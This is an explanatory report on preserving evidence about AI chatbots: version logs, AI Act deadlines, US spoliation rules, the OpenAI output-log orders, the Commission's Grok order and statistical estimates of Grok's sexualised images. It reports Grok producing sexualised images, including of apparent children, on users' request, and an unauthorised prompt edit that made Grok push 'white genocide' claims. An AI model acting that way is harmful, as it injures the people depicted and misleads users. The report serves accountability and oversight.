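| Definition of substantial modification | 2 February 2025 |
| Documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53) | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models released before 2 August 2025 |
| Articles 12, 18 and 19 and Annex IV, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
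| Articles 12, 18 and 19 and Annex IV, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start will remain exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. To prove that an exempt system has changed significantly, a regulator may need records from a period when the Act did not require any.

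The ban on undressing tools, which took effect in December 2026, does not require a version log either, but it applies to a provider whose tool could foreseeably and reproducibly make such images and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the amending regulation, safeguards are adequate if they meet the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A provider that relies on its safeguards can show this much more easily if it knows when each one was live.

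### Vehicle software and a draft standard for AI logs

Car makers already have to link each approved function to its software. They need official approval for a vehicle type before they can sell it, and an update could change something the authority approved. *UN Regulation No 156*, in force since January 2021, therefore sets rules for managing updates. It comes from UNECE, the United Nations commission under which countries agree common vehicle rules.

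The system relies on a software identification number, the RXSWIN. According to the testing company UL Solutions, the number for steering software begins with RX79, because steering falls under UN Regulation 79, and continues with the manufacturer's code for that version. A technician can read the number from the vehicle. According to the software company itemis, the manufacturer must be able to show at any time which software versions the number stands for, and must check whether each update affects the approval.

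A chatbot provider could similarly print a code beside every answer to identify the combination of weights, system prompt, filters and settings that produced it, although the AI Act does not require this. The Paris user's screenshot would then include the code, so the investigator would not need file R31.

The comparison has limits. A car stays with its owner and keeps its software until the next update, so an investigator can check the manufacturer's records against the car itself, but a chatbot user has only the output. No authority approves an ordinary chatbot before release, so the investigator also has no approved configuration to compare with a later one.

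An international standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, was nearly finished in mid-2026. Voting on an earlier draft closed on 11 February, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC DIS 24970*. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported on 5 June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage. A European companion, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out to national standards bodies for comment in May. Smith noted that neither was final.

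The international standard mainly covers what happens while a system runs. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German electrical-engineering association VDE, outlines the 2025 draft and lists three triggers for a log entry: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Entries contain details such as error codes, the time and identifiers for the components involved. The draft prescribes no fixed format. Such a log cannot replace a version log, but if both use the same component identifiers, an investigator can trace a single answer to the versions that produced it, even when the provider assigned requests to versions at random.

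### What providers publish voluntarily

Dated model names and fixed model IDs identify the weights a developer is using, but not the server-side configuration that runs them. In November 2023 OpenAI added a field called system_fingerprint to its API responses, which contains a code for that configuration. If a developer sends the same request twice and the code differs, the configuration has changed. The developer can't tell from the code what changed, and OpenAI warned that outputs might differ slightly even when the code stayed the same. People who use the ChatGPT app do not see the field.

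Release notes explain changes, but the provider decides what to include and when to publish them. OpenAI, for example, published its note on its mistaken cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time 25 days after the change.

xAI has gone further with system prompts. The unauthorised edit that it reported in May 2025 had circumvented its review process and made Grok bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company then promised stricter checks and put Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. GitHub uses a version-control system, Git, that links each saved version to the one before it by a hash. If xAI rewrote the history, anyone who had kept an earlier copy could detect it.

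The dates in xAI's published prompt history show when xAI saved a change, which may differ from when the change reached users. The public also cannot check that the live product uses the published prompts. The history covers only the prompts, so it cannot document the filters and the paying-user limit that xAI added to Grok's image tool in January 2026.

### Cost, trade secrets and self-serving records

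Logging every change takes little extra work, even for a provider that changes its product often, because an entry takes a few hundred characters and engineers need most of the information anyway to undo a bad release. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o in about a day because it had kept that version and knew which one it was. Companies that run many small trials at once have a stronger case that documenting every change is impractical, because they have to store a version label with every answer. So do small firms that have to write formal documentation, though the 2026 amendments allow smaller companies to use a simplified form for Annex IV. Keeping the old models is a separate and larger expense.

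System prompts and filter rules can also be trade secrets, and publishing a filter's rules would help people get around it. But a provider can give them to a regulator without making them public. The Commission's AI Office must protect legitimate business secrets when it gives companies access to its case file, though it may disclose what it needs to prove an infringement. Hash deposits do not reveal the log either, as long as the company adds a long random value to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess a short entry and confirm the guess by comparing hashes. Private claimants such as Offlimits cannot demand the log as a regulator can, and may need a court to order its disclosure.

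A company may write its log in its own interest, leaving out an embarrassing trial or describing an emergency repair as routine. Penalties deter some of this. The AI Office can fine a company that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Rule 803(6) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a company's record is admissible if someone made it at or near the time of the event as a regular practice, unless the other side shows that it is untrustworthy. An automatic entry from the day of a release will usually meet that test, but a chronology that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit may not.

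An investigator can rely more on entries that damage the company, such as "Medical tests not run", because the company had little reason to invent them. Claims that favour the company need support from other sources, such as staff messages, cloud-computing bills or users' saved outputs. If the log lists a filter as active on a certain day, but ten users have screenshots dated that day of an answer it should have blocked, the investigator has reason to doubt that entry and to check the ones around it more closely.

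## Duties and orders to preserve evidence

A version log can show which model, prompt and filter produced an answer, but an investigator can test them only if the company still has them. Companies routinely delete old components and conversations to save storage or because users ask them to. Sometimes the law requires a company to stop deleting them even without an order. Otherwise, a court or regulator has to issue a preservation order, a binding instruction to keep material that the company might delete or alter.

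### When the duty begins without an order

In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence comes from case law and begins when a party should reasonably anticipate litigation. A lawsuit or a letter from a claimant's lawyer clearly triggers it. A regulator's inquiry often does, because it makes a lawsuit likely. A single complaint about a product with hundreds of millions of users may not, unless it describes a serious injury. Once the duty begins, the company has to impose a litigation hold, which means suspending routine deletion of relevant material and telling its staff to keep it.

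If the company loses evidence it had a duty to keep, it has committed spoliation. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out the consequences for electronic evidence in federal civil cases. The federal judge Paul W. Grimm (2015) explains that the rule does not create the duty. Before imposing consequences under the rule, a court must find that the party should have preserved the information in anticipation of litigation, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that further discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) cannot restore or replace what is missing.

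If the loss harmed the other side's case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure that harm, such as barring the company from relying on the records that survived or letting the jury hear about the loss. The harshest sanctions require a finding that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the information, and gross negligence is not enough. If the court makes that finding, it may presume that the lost material was unfavourable to the company, instruct the jury to presume it, or decide the whole case against the company.

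Until 2015, Rule 37(e) generally protected a party that lost data through the "routine, good-faith operation" of a computer system. The committee that rewrote the rule found that this protection had not adequately addressed the growth of electronic data, according to its note, reproduced by e-Discovery Team. A federal court can still consider routine operation when deciding whether a company took reasonable steps to preserve data, but routine operation alone is no longer a defence.

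Destroying records can also be a crime. Anyone who knowingly does so to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not yet begun.

### A model overwritten by a routine update

Suppose the user who received the blood-pressure advice lives in Ohio, and her lawyer writes to the provider on 10 March. On 2 April the provider replaces weights W8 with W9, in a release it planned in January. A week later its storage system automatically deletes W8.

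The provider could have released W9 and kept a copy of W8, so the release itself destroys nothing. W8 is lost a week later, when the duty to preserve has been in force for almost a month. The federal rules define electronic information broadly enough to cover a file of weights. A provider that keeps old versions in case it has to undo a release would struggle to show that keeping one more was unreasonable. It also could not recreate W8, since training on the same data again would almost certainly produce different weights. By contrast, the provider replaced system prompt P12 on 4 March, before the lawyer wrote, and an engineer may be able to retrieve the old text from the code history.

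Whether the loss prejudices the user depends on what she has to prove. If the parties disagree only about whether the chatbot gave the advice, the output log may settle it. If she claims that the product was defective, her experts will want to measure how often W8 gave such advice and test whether a simple filter would have stopped it, and they need the model to do that.

The January plan suggests that the provider had an innocent reason for the release, but Rule 37(e) concerns the provider's intent in deleting the old model. A court would want to know whether anyone told the storage team about the lawyer's letter, and whether the provider kept other retired models but not this one.

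Courts have not established how serious a complaint about a chatbot must be before its provider should expect a lawsuit. It is also unclear whether the duty to preserve evidence covers trial versions that the claimant never used, or whether the provider must keep the whole system in a form that can be run again. Saved weights, prompts and filters may be useless without the server software that connected them.

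An AI provider may never have stored some of the system state, such as a router's choice of model for one message. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California treated data held briefly in a server's memory as electronic information and ordered a file-sharing website to start recording it. The court did not punish the site for failing to record the data earlier, because the site had believed in good faith that it had no duty to do so. A judge might similarly order an AI provider to start recording router decisions without penalising it for failing to record them earlier.

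No US court appears to have decided whether a provider must preserve retired weights, system prompts or filters. The question could arise in San Francisco, where the California Superior Court coordinated twelve product-liability cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?* (Austin, 2026). Several of the suits over ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT that month. A provider can remove a model from a product without deleting its weights, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI deleted GPT-4o's weights.

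California's own rules would govern a dispute about them. State law still protects a party from most sanctions when the routine, good-faith operation of a system overwrites data. But in *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a state appeals court held that this protection does not cover data lost after litigation became reasonably foreseeable. A provider that deleted a model while defending a lawsuit about it could hardly rely on this protection.

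### The OpenAI output logs

The best-known preservation order against an AI company concerns users' conversations with ChatGPT. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, and other news organisations followed. They claim that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces the articles in its answers, so the logs of those answers are direct evidence. OpenAI kept tens of billions of conversations but deleted others, including those that users had asked it to delete.

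In January 2025 the newspapers asked the court to stop the deletions. Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked OpenAI whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not said whether it would do so without an order, and the newspapers had submitted figures suggesting the deletions were extensive. Wang's *Order* (2025), issued on 13 May, required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". It covered only future deletions, including those that users requested or privacy laws required.

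OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' choices and the privacy laws of many countries, and that the deleted conversations would add little to the billions it had kept. On 16 May Wang declined to change the order. She had earlier described a hypothetical user who gets Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the conversations. If such users are more likely than others to delete their history, the remaining logs will understate the copying, and sampling more of them will not correct the error. At a hearing on 27 May she assured OpenAI that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", as Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports.

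On 3 June OpenAI (2025) took its objection to District Judge Sidney Stein, who rejected it on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Neither judge had evidence of how many users had deleted conversations for this reason. The possibility was enough because the conversations that could test it would be deleted without an order.

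The two sides later agreed to end the broad duty, and the court approved their terms on 9 October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion from 26 September. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to website domains that the newspapers had identified. The agreement did not change the parties' obligations under Rule 37(e).

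### The sample of 20 million conversations

The newspapers had asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and agreed to start with 20 million. OpenAI then declined to hand over the full sample and offered to search it for relevant conversations instead. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and in December refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). OpenAI argued against the order in a brief to Stein on 10 December, but he upheld it on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his view that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. The sample was a tiny part of the total, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a court order restricted who could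 see what remained.

By then, OpenAI had delivered a version in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation. Wang called it "unusable" at a hearing in January, and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on the 22nd.

These details come from a motion for sanctions that the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed on 9 July, and much of the rest of it is allegation. The newspapers say that OpenAI let more than a million of the selected conversations disappear after the parties had agreed on the sample, then replaced them, and that it substituted another 731,402 because of a processing error. The sample still contains 20 million conversations, but it could be biased because the missing ones may differ from their replacements, which is the reason Wang gave in May 2025. The newspapers also accuse OpenAI of compressing tens of billions of logs, which made them unsearchable,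 and of hiding its ability to search others. OpenAI called the accusations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. In August it said that the newspapers wanted to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, as MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports.

The motion shows how a preservation order can change what a claimant has to prove. The newspapers rely on prejudice to argue that OpenAI should not be allowed to use the sample, and on intent to ask for a jury instruction about the deletions. They also ask the court to treat as established that ChatGPT systematically reproduced their work, and argue that prejudice alone justifies this under Rule 37(e). That argument looks weak, because the committee behind the 2015 rule warned courts not to use the prejudice provision to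 impose measures reserved for intentional destruction. But the newspapers also invoke Rule 37(b), which covers disobedience of a court order and does not require intent. If Wang finds that OpenAI broke her May 2025 order, the newspapers may get much of what they want without proving intent.

No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December, and a decision on the main copyright claims was still pending on 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

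An output log records a system's past answers, but unlike a snapshot of the system, it cannot be tested with new questions. A log can show that ChatGPT reproduced an article on a certain day, but an expert cannot use it to find out how ChatGPT would have answered a reworded request, or whether a filter would have blocked the copying. The frequency of bad answers in a log also depends on what users asked. Even identifying the system state behind an old conversation may be difficult. The newspapers say OpenAI told them it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its logs.

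Logs can still show what a product did before a fix. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). If those logs contain more copying than later ones, the filter may be the reason, although users' requests and the models also changed.

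### The Commission's order to keep Grok material

Article 72 of the Digital Services Act lets the European Commission require a very large platform or search engine to keep all the documents the Commission considers necessary to assess compliance. The Commission can do this without proving a breach or opening a formal investigation. It can also demand access to the company's databases and algorithms, and explanations of them. A company that intentionally or negligently disobeys risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual worldwide turnover.

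On 8 January 2026 the Commission announced that it had ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. This extended an order from January 2025 about X's recommendation algorithms. The new order came in time to cover the changes of 9, 14 and 20 January, but xAI had already strengthened its filters around 4 January. If the company overwrote the old filters then, the order came too late to preserve them. The case is still open, and the order expires on 31 December unless the Commission extends it or has already done so.

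The order's scope is less certain than its dates. Article 72 refers to "documents", and the Commission has not published a ruling on whether that includes model weights or a working copy of a filter. The article binds X as the platform's provider, but xAI trained and maintained Grok. The Commission could argue that X must keep whatever it can obtain from xAI, its sister company, but a clearer order would name each component and the company that holds it.

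An order can also use a date to specify one version of something that keeps changing. In an August 2026 subpoena to OpenAI about a security incident, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) referred to a company blog post "as that blog post existed as of August 6, 2026". A regulator could specify a system's state by date and time in the same way, but this helps only if someone kept a copy of the system in that state.

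### What Article 73(6) of the AI Act forbids

The AI Act has a narrower rule on changes after a serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. After reporting the incident, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out "any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes.

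The provider has to inform the authorities before making the change but does not need their permission, and the article does not oblige it to keep a copy of the old system. It can also investigate freely as long as it does not alter the system, for example by reading logs or experimenting on a duplicate.

Article 73(6) restricts an investigation that alters the system and separately requires corrective action, but no court has decided whether a repair counts as part of the investigation. A provider could argue that an emergency patch is a correction and needs no advance notice. An authority could answer that engineers often diagnose a fault by changing one component after another, so the patch is part of the investigation.

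The restriction also leaves a gap in time, because it applies only after the provider reports the incident. The provider usually has up to 15 days to report, or 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that changes the system before reporting might not breach this paragraph, even if the change makes the cause of the incident impossible to establish.

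Article 73(6) would not have stopped xAI from changing Grok in January, because image generators are not usually high-risk systems. The article applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but it will probably have little practical effect until the postponed high-risk duties apply in December 2027.

### Freezing a harmful product or fixing it

To keep the evidence intact, a regulator could order a company not to change its product. Such an order would have been hard to defend in the Grok case, because each day it was in force could have added about 270,000 sexualised images, at the rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated.

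The company could instead switch off the harmful function and leave the underlying system unchanged. Switching off Grok's image tool would have stopped the images and preserved the model that made them. But shutting down a whole product may harm people who depend on it, such as patients who use it to manage their medicines.

Evidence does not have to remain in public use to be preserved, so the conflict between preserving it and fixing the product is usually less severe than it looks. Engineers can copy a system prompt in seconds. A large model takes longer, but the provider normally has a stored copy already, since it needs one to start new servers, and mainly has to stop anyone from deleting it. The hard cases involve material that nobody can copy in time or that belongs to someone else. If people are in danger, the company should stop the harm first and save what it can, recording what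 it changed and what it lost. A US court would probably consider the emergency when deciding whether the company's steps were reasonable.

### Taking a snapshot before the patch

Drug makers keep reserve samples of the batches they sell, and an AI provider can similarly keep a snapshot of the system state before changing it. The procedure could run as follows:

1. The provider blocks the dangerous function or narrows access to it, and records the time. This changes the outermost layer and leaves the model and its filters intact.
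2. Engineers use the version log to list every combination of components that users were receiving, including trials and regional versions.
3. They copy the weights, system prompts, filters, router rules, tool definitions, settings and access rules, along with the server software needed to run them.
4. They calculate a hash of each file and deposit the hashes outside the company.
5. In a closed environment, they send the same set of requests to the copy and to the original system, and save the answers. A large difference in the results suggests that the copy is incomplete.
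6. They apply the patch, repeat the requests and record the results. The snapshot then goes into storage that the company's automatic deletion cannot reach.

If the first step must happen within minutes, the engineers should save the access rules before changing them. A regulator could send an observer for the later steps or specify some of the test requests, which would make it harder for the provider to choose only easy ones.

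Storing a model is cheap. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, which is close to ordinary list prices for cloud storage, one copy costs about $40 a month. Running the model is more expensive. The weights alone fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which costs $75 an hour at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. A company can therefore afford to store many models but will not want to keep them all ready for use. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, with rare exceptions. The promise does not extend to every prompt, filter and setting used with those weights.

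Engineers' time may cost more than storage, especially at a provider that runs dozens of trials at once. Such a provider can save each large file once and record which files it used together and when. Output logs are a separate expense because they grow with every conversation and contain users' private information.

A snapshot may be incomplete because another company supplies part of the product. A business that builds a customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's model can save its own prompt but has no copy of the weights. It can ask the supplier to preserve them, or write that duty into the contract, but a regulator may need to order the supplier directly. According to the sanctions motion, OpenAI told the newspapers that it did not possess or control its business customers' logs.

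If the chatbot searched the web before it answered, even a perfect copy of the model will find different pages a year later. The provider has to save the original pages when it saves the answer, or an investigator may be unable to tell whether a false statement came from the model or a website.

Stored weights also need protection. A thief who copies an old image model could use it without the filters the provider later added, and a regulator that collects models from several companies would become an attractive target. Keeping the weights encrypted and offline reduces the risk. The provider can hold the copy while an outside body keeps part of the decryption key, so neither can open it alone. An image generator's saved outputs may be illegal to possess, so a company should agree with the police or regulator on how to handle them before it runs any tests.

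### Privacy law and orders to delete models

A company may have a duty to keep data as evidence and also a duty to erase it. The GDPR gives people in the EU a right to have their personal data deleted in many circumstances. The right does not apply where a company needs the data to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. A legal obligation to keep the data can also override the right, but only if it comes from EU law or the law of an EU member state, so an American court order does not qualify by itself.

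The exception for legal claims may still cover an American lawsuit, but a company has to show that it needs the particular data. Keeping every European conversation because a few might contain newspaper articles is hard to justify. The October 2025 agreement avoided this dispute by releasing European, Swiss and British conversations from the duty to preserve them. It also meant the conversations OpenAI had set aside that summer could no longer represent its users worldwide.

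In *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), the lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. They conclude that courts will not accept a conflict with privacy law as a complete excuse for destroying evidence. One case is limited support for that conclusion, but the advice is practical, because a company that can pause deletion for a thousand relevant accounts has a much better argument against an order covering every account.

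A snapshot of the model raises fewer privacy problems than a store of conversations because it does not contain the output log, but it may still contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because someone may be able to extract that data from it.

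Authorities sometimes order a company to delete the model itself. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. In 2022 the agency reached a similar settlement with the weight-loss company WW International over children's data. Such an order stops a company from profiting from data it should not have used, but it can destroy evidence. A person wrongly identified by a facial-recognition system may need the model to show how often it made such mistakes.

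The New York Times's original complaint against OpenAI asked the court to order the destruction of GPT models that contain the newspaper's work, while its lawyers were demanding that OpenAI preserve evidence. The two requests are compatible if the destruction comes after the judgment and any appeals. Other people's cases may take longer, so a court that orders deletion should first find out whether anyone else needs the model as evidence. It can then let an independent custodian keep one sealed copy, which the company cannot use, until those cases end.

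The FTC has allowed companies to preserve evidence even when ordering them to delete data. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data, required the company to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. The order exempted material that a government agency requested or that a law or court order required the company to keep.

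## Outputs captured at the time by users, researchers and regulators

If a provider overwrote a filter before anyone asked for it, no order can bring it back, but the product's output often survives in screenshots, downloaded images, exported conversations and researchers' collections. For a past version, a dated capture may be the only evidence that the provider does not control. A claimant can also use it to start a case before a court orders the provider to open its records.

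Public outputs disappear too, so people have to capture them early. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) describes a sample of images that Grok posted on X around New Year, including 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children. Engadget reports that only 29% of those 101 were still accessible on X on 15 January. X had good reason to remove the rest, but a researcher who began searching that day would have missed most of them unless they had the images' direct web addresses, which still worked.

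### What a good capture records

A cropped screenshot of the chatbot's advice to double her dose would give the Paris user only weak evidence, because it could leave out an earlier message saying that her doctor had ordered the increase. An investigator also needs more than the displayed text to match the answer to the provider's version log.

| What to record | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
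| Full conversation | All 14 messages, including attachments | Earlier messages can change the answer |
| Account type and settings | Paid adult account, memory switched off | Access rules and trials differ between accounts |
| Region | France, no VPN | Filter F5 covered only the EU and UK |
| Interface | Phone app, with its version number | Each route can have its own filters |
| Time | 3 March, 14:20 UTC | W8 and W7 were both live at that minute |
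| Files | Exported conversation or original image | A screenshot loses the data stored inside a file |
| Hash | SHA-256 of each file, deposited the same day | Reveals any later alteration |
| Attempts | 20 tries, 1 bad answer, all 20 saved | Separates a common fault from a rare one |

The Grok case shows why testers need to record location, settings and time. In mid-January xAI blocked images of people in revealing clothing only in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to Insurance Journal's *Baltimore Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual ‘Deepfakes’* (2026), so testers in two countries could get different results. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* reports that Grok's safeguards failed even with Kids Mode switched on, a finding that is meaningful only if the tester recorded the setting. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) date the paying-user limit to 8 January in their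 New York Times article, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, while most accounts give the 9th. Time zones probably explain the difference, but an image marked only "8 January" could have been made before or after the change.

A hash can reveal only changes made to a file after the hash was calculated. Anyone can rewrite a chatbot's answer in a web browser, take a screenshot and hash the fake. A continuous screen recording that starts before the first message makes this harder, as does a second witness. The Berkeley Protocol, guidance on online evidence from the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, recommends keeping the web address, the page's source code, the collector's details and a hash. It deals mainly with material that is already online. But someone testing a chatbot creates the material and can keep trying until something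 bad appears, so a record of the attempts that produced nothing bad matters as much as the hash.

### Sampling Grok's public images

Grok's replies on X were public, so outsiders could collect them in bulk. The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had posted between 29 December and 8 January. An AI classifier, which Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, labelled 12,995 of them (65%) as photorealistic sexualised images of people. The Center extrapolated from the sample and estimated that Grok had posted 3,002,712 such images in that period.

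A random sample of this size gives a precise percentage. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0066

That is 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images either way. Mistakes by the classifier could matter far more. The Center reports an F1 score of 95%, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged images that really were sexualised, with recall (R), the share of sexualised images that the classifier flagged:

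F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The true number is the flagged number multiplied by precision and divided by recall. If both are 95%, false alarms and misses cancel out and the estimate stays at 3 million. But F1 is also 95% if the classifier caught every sexualised image and 9.5% of its flags were wrong, in which case the true number is about 2.7 million. If instead every flag was correct and the classifier missed 9.5% of the sexualised images, the true number is about 3.3 million. The published score is therefore consistent with a range about ten times as wide as the sampling error, even if the score holds for the whole sample.

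People reviewed the images the AI had flagged as showing children to confirm that the person was clearly under 18. This removes false alarms but cannot recover images the AI missed. The Center scaled the 101 images up to an estimated 23,338. Because 101 is a small count, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Some of the 3 million images may have been lawful. The Center included images of people in swimwear in its definition. It did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many people had consented, how many of the originals were already sexualised, or how many images showed no real person. Consent is central to the Amsterdam ban and to the British offence of creating intimate images, so although the estimate measures the scale of the problem, it is not a count of offences.

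Other teams used different methods and got results of the same order of magnitude. Conger and colleagues at the Times got a count of 4.4 million Grok images over nine days from Tweet Binder, an analytics company. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Bloomberg reported that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January. The equivalent daily rates are about 273,000 for the Center, at least 200,000 for the Times and 161,000 for Oh. The three results cover different days and use different definitions, so they need not match closely.

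The European non-profit AI Forensics collected a sample on 2 January, before any of the known fixes. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes this sample of 20,000 images, which Grok had made for about 8,500 users since 25 December. Google's Gemini model classified 53% as containing people in minimal attire and 2% as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked the second group by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of the same size, but that sample covered a later period and the count also included sexual poses. Bouchaud did not report how many images existed in total or describe the sample as random, and sensibly did not extrapolate from it. The manual check of the main percentages covered 100 images, too few to rule out an error of several percentage points.

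Unlike the Center's sample, this one includes the users' requests, which were public, so Bouchaud could read them. Under a picture that a teenager had posted of herself, other users asked Grok to put her in a bikini and then in a sexual pose, and Grok complied. In a separate collection of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, 97.5% of those who summoned it in a reply did so under someone else's post. That points to a lack of consent, although the figure covers every kind of request, including ordinary questions. AI Forensics' follow-up, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), describes all 50,000 posts as image requests, whereas Bouchaud had put the share at a quarter or more, a discrepancy that a defence lawyer would find.

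Researchers can take such samples only while the platform lets them. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. In 2023 Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over an earlier collection of X data. A judge dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026. The samples also exclude whatever people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

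A court will probably test the estimates. On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies, including the former xAI, now SpaceX Super Intelligence, under state consumer-protection law. Both suits draw heavily on journalists' investigations, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and would have to prove the number at trial. If the court counts violations by image or by user, worldwide totals will not be enough, because they don't show how many images or users were in Virginia.

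### Regulators' own test accounts

A regulator that creates its own accounts can choose their age, region and settings and save every answer. Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok on 17 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom wrote in its *Transparency notice* (2023), a web page it keeps updating, that its researchers would use Ofcom-managed accounts and devices in February and March and record how the services functioned. The audit was part of its investigation of X, and Ofcom has not published the results.

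The audit began after the January changes, so it could show whether those fixes were working on Ofcom's accounts while Offlimits was testing Grok for the Amsterdam case. Ofcom has to rely on X's records and other people's captures for evidence from January itself. It could avoid this in future by having accounts ready before a scandal and saving the first results on the day complaints arrive.

Ofcom also announced its tests in public, so X knew they were coming. A company that can recognise a regulator's account could give it stricter filters than everyone else gets. There is no evidence that X did so. Ofcom said it would use accounts that nobody could link to it, where necessary, for separate checks from summer 2026 on how platforms handle illegal content.

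Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026), published on 22 June, covers the chatbots ChatGPT, Grok and Snapchat's My AI, and the companion app Talkie. Researchers create accounts for fictional users aged 13 to 17 and for adults, and record everything according to a "structured fieldwork protocol". If a child's account and an adult's account receive different answers to the same request, access rules or age-based filters are a likely cause, but the difference could also be due to chance. Ofcom expected to finish by the end of 2026. It also planned to send queries through the paid interfaces that developers use, but those results may not apply to the consumer apps, which add their own system prompts and filters.

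### Users' own chat histories

People who sue over a chatbot's advice often have the whole conversation. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide relied on ChatGPT conversations they had found on his phone. OpenAI replied in November that the complaint quoted the conversations selectively. It gave the court fuller transcripts under seal and said that ChatGPT had directed their son to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and give harmful advice in another, so a court needs the full record to judge.

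ChatGPT users can export their history as a file that includes the time of each message and a label for the model that answered. OpenAI would find it hard to dispute a file its own system generated, but the label does not identify the system prompt or filters. ChatGPT can also draw on a user's earlier conversations, so one exported chat may not contain everything that influenced the answer. Because these histories come from people who believe the product harmed them, nobody can use them to estimate how often such harm occurs.

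Missing captures can also hurt providers. In a lawsuit over Grok, xAI wants to hold the plaintiffs to its user terms. According to KQED, the plaintiffs' lawyers replied that the company had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had never specified which plaintiff saw which one. The company had also revised its terms during the lawsuit.

### How an American court admits a capture

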